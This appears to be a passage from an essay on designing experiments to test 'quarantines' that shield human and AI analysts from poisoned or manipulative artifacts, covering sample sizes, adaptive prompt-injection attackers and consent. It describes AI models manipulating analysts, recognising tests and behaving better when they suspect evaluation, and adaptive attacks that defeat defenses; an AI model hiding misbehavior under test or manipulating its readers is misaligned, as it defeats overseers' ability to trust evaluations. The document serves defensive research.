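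To test a quarantine, the benchmark would need to count refusals as results, because attackers may provoke them on purpose. Its averages currently leave out ungraded runs, which makes sense when measuring skill. In the public test, GPT-6 Astra produced a gradable result for only 181 of the 262 variants, largely because it often refused on safety grounds.

SRE-Bench covers only programs. Testing a quarantine against forged documents and conversations would require new artifacts, and it is harder to build in a true answer about who wrote something than about what a program does. Researchers could commission the documents so that they know the real author.

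### The five groups

The experiment randomly assigns analysts to one of five arrangements, with separate draws for people and AI systems. In every arrangement, a separate decision-maker receives the output and decides whether to release the artifact.

| Group | How the analyst works | What the decision-maker receives |
|---|---|---|
| No quarantine | On a machine that appears to have internet access | A free written report |
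| Network isolation only | Offline | A free written report |
| Restricted output | Offline | A verdict from a fixed list and a few short answers that software can check |
| Warden | Offline, with a second AI giving private warnings | A free written report |
| Two independent readers | Offline, without contact between the readers | Two reports, with release only if both call the file harmless |

The first group's internet access should be simulated, and someone should check that it is, given what happened in Anthropic's misconfigured tests.

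The group with only network isolation is partly a check on the experiment. Isolation should prevent some forbidden actions but have little effect on verdicts, since Breitinger and colleagues found that it protects "the workstation, not the conclusion". If verdicts improve anyway, the strict surroundings may have made analysts more careful, which would also improve verdicts in the other offline groups.

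As with several gatekeepers, a second reader helps less if the same argument tends to fool both. If each reader wrongly clears 30 percent of poisoned malware files, both clear the same 9 percent when their mistakes are independent, but 19.5 percent when the mistakes have a correlation of 0.5. Requiring both readers to clear a file also delays more harmless files. If each reader wrongly flags 10 percent of them and the mistakes are independent, the rule delays 19 percent. A fair comparison would also give some single readers twice as much time, because a second reader doubles the labor.

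Certified examiners should be spread evenly across the groups because, according to Forensic Resources, certification was the only factor associated with better scores in Guttman and colleagues' study. Analysts should also have their usual tools. The model that accepted the triceratops claim had received the photographs only as text. When Breitinger and his colleagues gave it a way to process the images, its output identified the contradiction between the note and the pictures.

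Finally, testers need to record whether each analyst read the planted material. In many of Breitinger and colleagues' other runs, the attack failed because the model never opened the note. Without that record, a quarantine would get credit for attacks that failed only because the analyst never saw them.

### Authors who revise their artifacts

A test with fixed attacks can make a weak defense look strong. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes, in which people wrote prompt injections, watched how the AI agent responded and tried again. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that attacks that adapted in this way raised the success rate against twelve defenses from nearly zero to over 90 percent.

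Kurakin and his colleagues automated the process with teams of AI agents that share notes and build on each other's best attempts. They tested 100 scenarios in which the attacker wanted the model to do something harmless but unrelated to its task, such as recording someone's vital signs while booking a tutor. They chose harmless goals because a model may refuse an action it recognizes as harmful, even if the planted text would otherwise have controlled it. Harmless goals are also safer when the analyst is a person.

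In the quarantine experiment, authors would first write their material without knowing the defense. They would then read a full description of it, practice on other analysts under the same rules, and revise for a fixed number of rounds. The final versions would go to analysts who had not taken part in the practice. Comparing the two stages would show how much of a quarantine's protection depends on authors not knowing how it works. The warden experiment had no such second stage.

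Authors need the same time and number of attempts against every arrangement, including no quarantine. If they adapted only to the warden, the warden would look worse than defenses tested on untargeted material. They must also leave the true answer unchanged and avoid software exploits, because exploits would test isolation instead of persuasion.

The comparison between human and AI analysts would still be uneven, because an author can try thousands of versions of an artifact on a copy of an AI analyst but only a few on people. If people do well, it might be partly because the author had less practice on them.

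### How many analysts the experiment needs

Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect, which is the test's power. They also accept a 5 percent risk of finding an effect where none exists, which is the significance level. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates in two groups of equal size, each group needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. For a fall from 65 to 30 percent, roughly what the warden achieved, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.2275 + 0.21) / 0.1225, or about 28. A slightly more exact version gives 31.

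| Failures without the quarantine | Failures with it | Analysts per group |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 30% | About 30 |
| 20% | 10% | About 200 |
| 5% | 2.5% | About 900 |

Small studies can show that a defense works against attacks that usually succeed, but showing that it halves the rate of a rare failure takes far more people than most laboratories employ.

These numbers are for a single comparison in which each analyst judges one poisoned artifact. Testing four quarantines against no quarantine takes four comparisons, and each could produce a false positive by chance. The simplest correction divides the 5 percent significance threshold by four, which raises the required group size from 30 analysts to about 44, or from 900 to about 1,300. Two good defenses are also hard to tell apart. If one fails 30 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, each group needs about 290 analysts.

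Giving each analyst several artifacts means the test needs fewer analysts, but each extra verdict adds less information because a gullible analyst tends to be fooled repeatedly. The equivalent number of independent verdicts is the total divided by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the number of artifacts per analyst and ρ is the correlation between one analyst's results. With ten artifacts each and a correlation of 0.1, 900 verdicts from 90 analysts are equivalent to about 474 independent ones. Variants of the same program also overlap, so SRE-Bench's 262 variants are not 262 independent artifacts.

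### What zero failures can prove

A quarantine that passes every trial may still fail later. If its true failure rate were 3 percent, the chance of passing 100 independent trials in a row would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or just under 5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence, 100 trials without a failure therefore rule out only rates above about 3 percent. When no trial fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 divided by the number of trials, so ruling out a rate above 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 trials.

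*Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) uses a more cautious formula, under which a failure rate of up to 6 percent is still possible after 60 trials with no failures. Its results also show why the type of artifact matters. Claude Opus resisted all 60 attacks in each of two scenarios but failed 30 out of 60 times in another, so someone who tested it only in the first two would have greatly underestimated its failure rate.

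Repeated attempts may not be independent. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker refined its methods over hundreds of rounds, and every defense that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Ordinary software that checked the model's replies for secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks. If those attacks were independent, the leak rate would probably be below 0.02 percent. But they came from a single attacker that built on its earlier attempts, so a different attacker might find a method this one never tried. The same caution applies when running one AI analyst thousands of times on one file.

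### Analysts who know about the test

People who join an experiment on deception will look for it. If half the artifacts are poisoned, participants may become much more suspicious than they would be at work. Wachowiak and colleagues included honest advisers so that people would be less likely to assume the AI was manipulative. A lower share of poisoned artifacts would be more realistic but require more analysts.

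AI analysts can often recognize a test without being told. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The newest model from each of the three leading companies scored higher than that company's older ones.

It's less clear how much this recognition changes what models do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reviews one study that found little effect and others in which models behaved more safely when they reasoned that they were being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognize the evaluation.

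Random assignment should make analysts in all five groups about equally suspicious, so the differences between groups are more trustworthy than the failure rates themselves. A laboratory could get more realistic rates by mixing test artifacts into ordinary work, as Sunde and Dror suggested for forensic examiners. It could also use Li and colleagues' method to check whether an AI analyst can tell test artifacts from real ones, and revise the test artifacts until it mostly can't.

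### Artifacts that behave well under test

Some malware does nothing harmful in a sandbox, and an AI system could similarly avoid manipulating anyone while it suspects a test. This matters when the artifact is an AI whose intentions nobody knows, but not when it is a fixed artifact that the researchers wrote themselves. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that training against hidden misbehavior reduced it in some OpenAI models but also made the models more aware of their situation, so part of the improvement may have come from the models recognizing the test.

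Testers can instruct a similar model to manipulate the analyst as well as it can, so the test doesn't depend on the original AI's cooperation. This measures how well the quarantine works against a real attempt, but not whether the original AI would make one. A session with the original AI without apparent manipulation should not count as a success for the quarantine, because the AI may not have tried.

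### Consent and debriefing

Researchers have to deceive participants to test manipulation, so they can't describe everything beforehand. Wachowiak and colleagues obtained consent before the study, explained its design afterwards and let people withdraw their data. An employer running unannounced tests could ask analysts to agree in advance that some artifacts over the coming year will be tests.

The debriefing should tell participants which planted claims they saw and give the evidence against each one. People who were fooled may be more likely to withdraw their data, which would distort the results, so researchers should report how many people in each group withdrew theirs.

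If researchers debrief participants the same day, they can't learn whether a false belief would have lasted for months, but waiting means knowingly leaving people misinformed. Waiting does less harm when the claims are about invented companies and people, and an ethics committee might then accept a delay of a week or two. When the claims are about real people, health or politics, researchers should correct the belief immediately and measure only what remains after the correction. Threats and appeals to personal troubles, which may have played a part in the secret AI box games, would be hard to justify at all.

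### Attackers stronger than any available

A quarantine may have to withstand a more persuasive AI than any that exists when people test it. Testers can partly address this by pairing today's strongest attackers with weaker defenders to recreate the difference in ability. Wachowiak and colleagues did this in simulations where the most capable model in each family played the adviser and the least capable played the user.

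Testers could repeat the experiment with a series of defenders and see how quickly failures increase as the capability gap widens. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) models a related problem, using the difference between two AIs' scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning to predict how often one can get the other to break its rules.

Suppose a quarantine fails 2 percent of the time when attacker and defender are equally capable, 5 percent when the defender is one step weaker and 12 percent when it is two steps weaker. The odds of failure multiply by about 2.6 with each step. If that trend continued, the quarantine would fail about 26 percent of the time at three steps and 48 percent at four. A developer could use such a trend to decide how capable an AI may become before the quarantine needs replacing.

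Some evidence supports the general trend. Kurakin and colleagues found that every model they tested became less resistant as the attacker became more capable, including models that had seemed robust on public tests. But a weak defender can be harder to fool. In Breitinger and colleagues' tests, some small models missed the planted note, while larger ones were more likely to recognize the deception. The most vulnerable models were capable enough to find the note but not to distrust it. A curve based only on weak defenders could therefore show the opposite trend.

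Human analysts are harder to weaken in a useful way. Testers could use novices, shorten the time or remove tools, but a hurried novice may not fail for the same reasons as an expert facing a far more persuasive AI. A stronger attacker might also use a kind of argument that no current system has tried, and tests with weaker defenders would not reveal it. Results for limits enforced by ordinary software are easier to extrapolate to stronger attackers, because an attacker that can send only one of eight categories still has eight choices however capable it becomes. Testers would then need to establish how much damage the worst of those eight answers could do.
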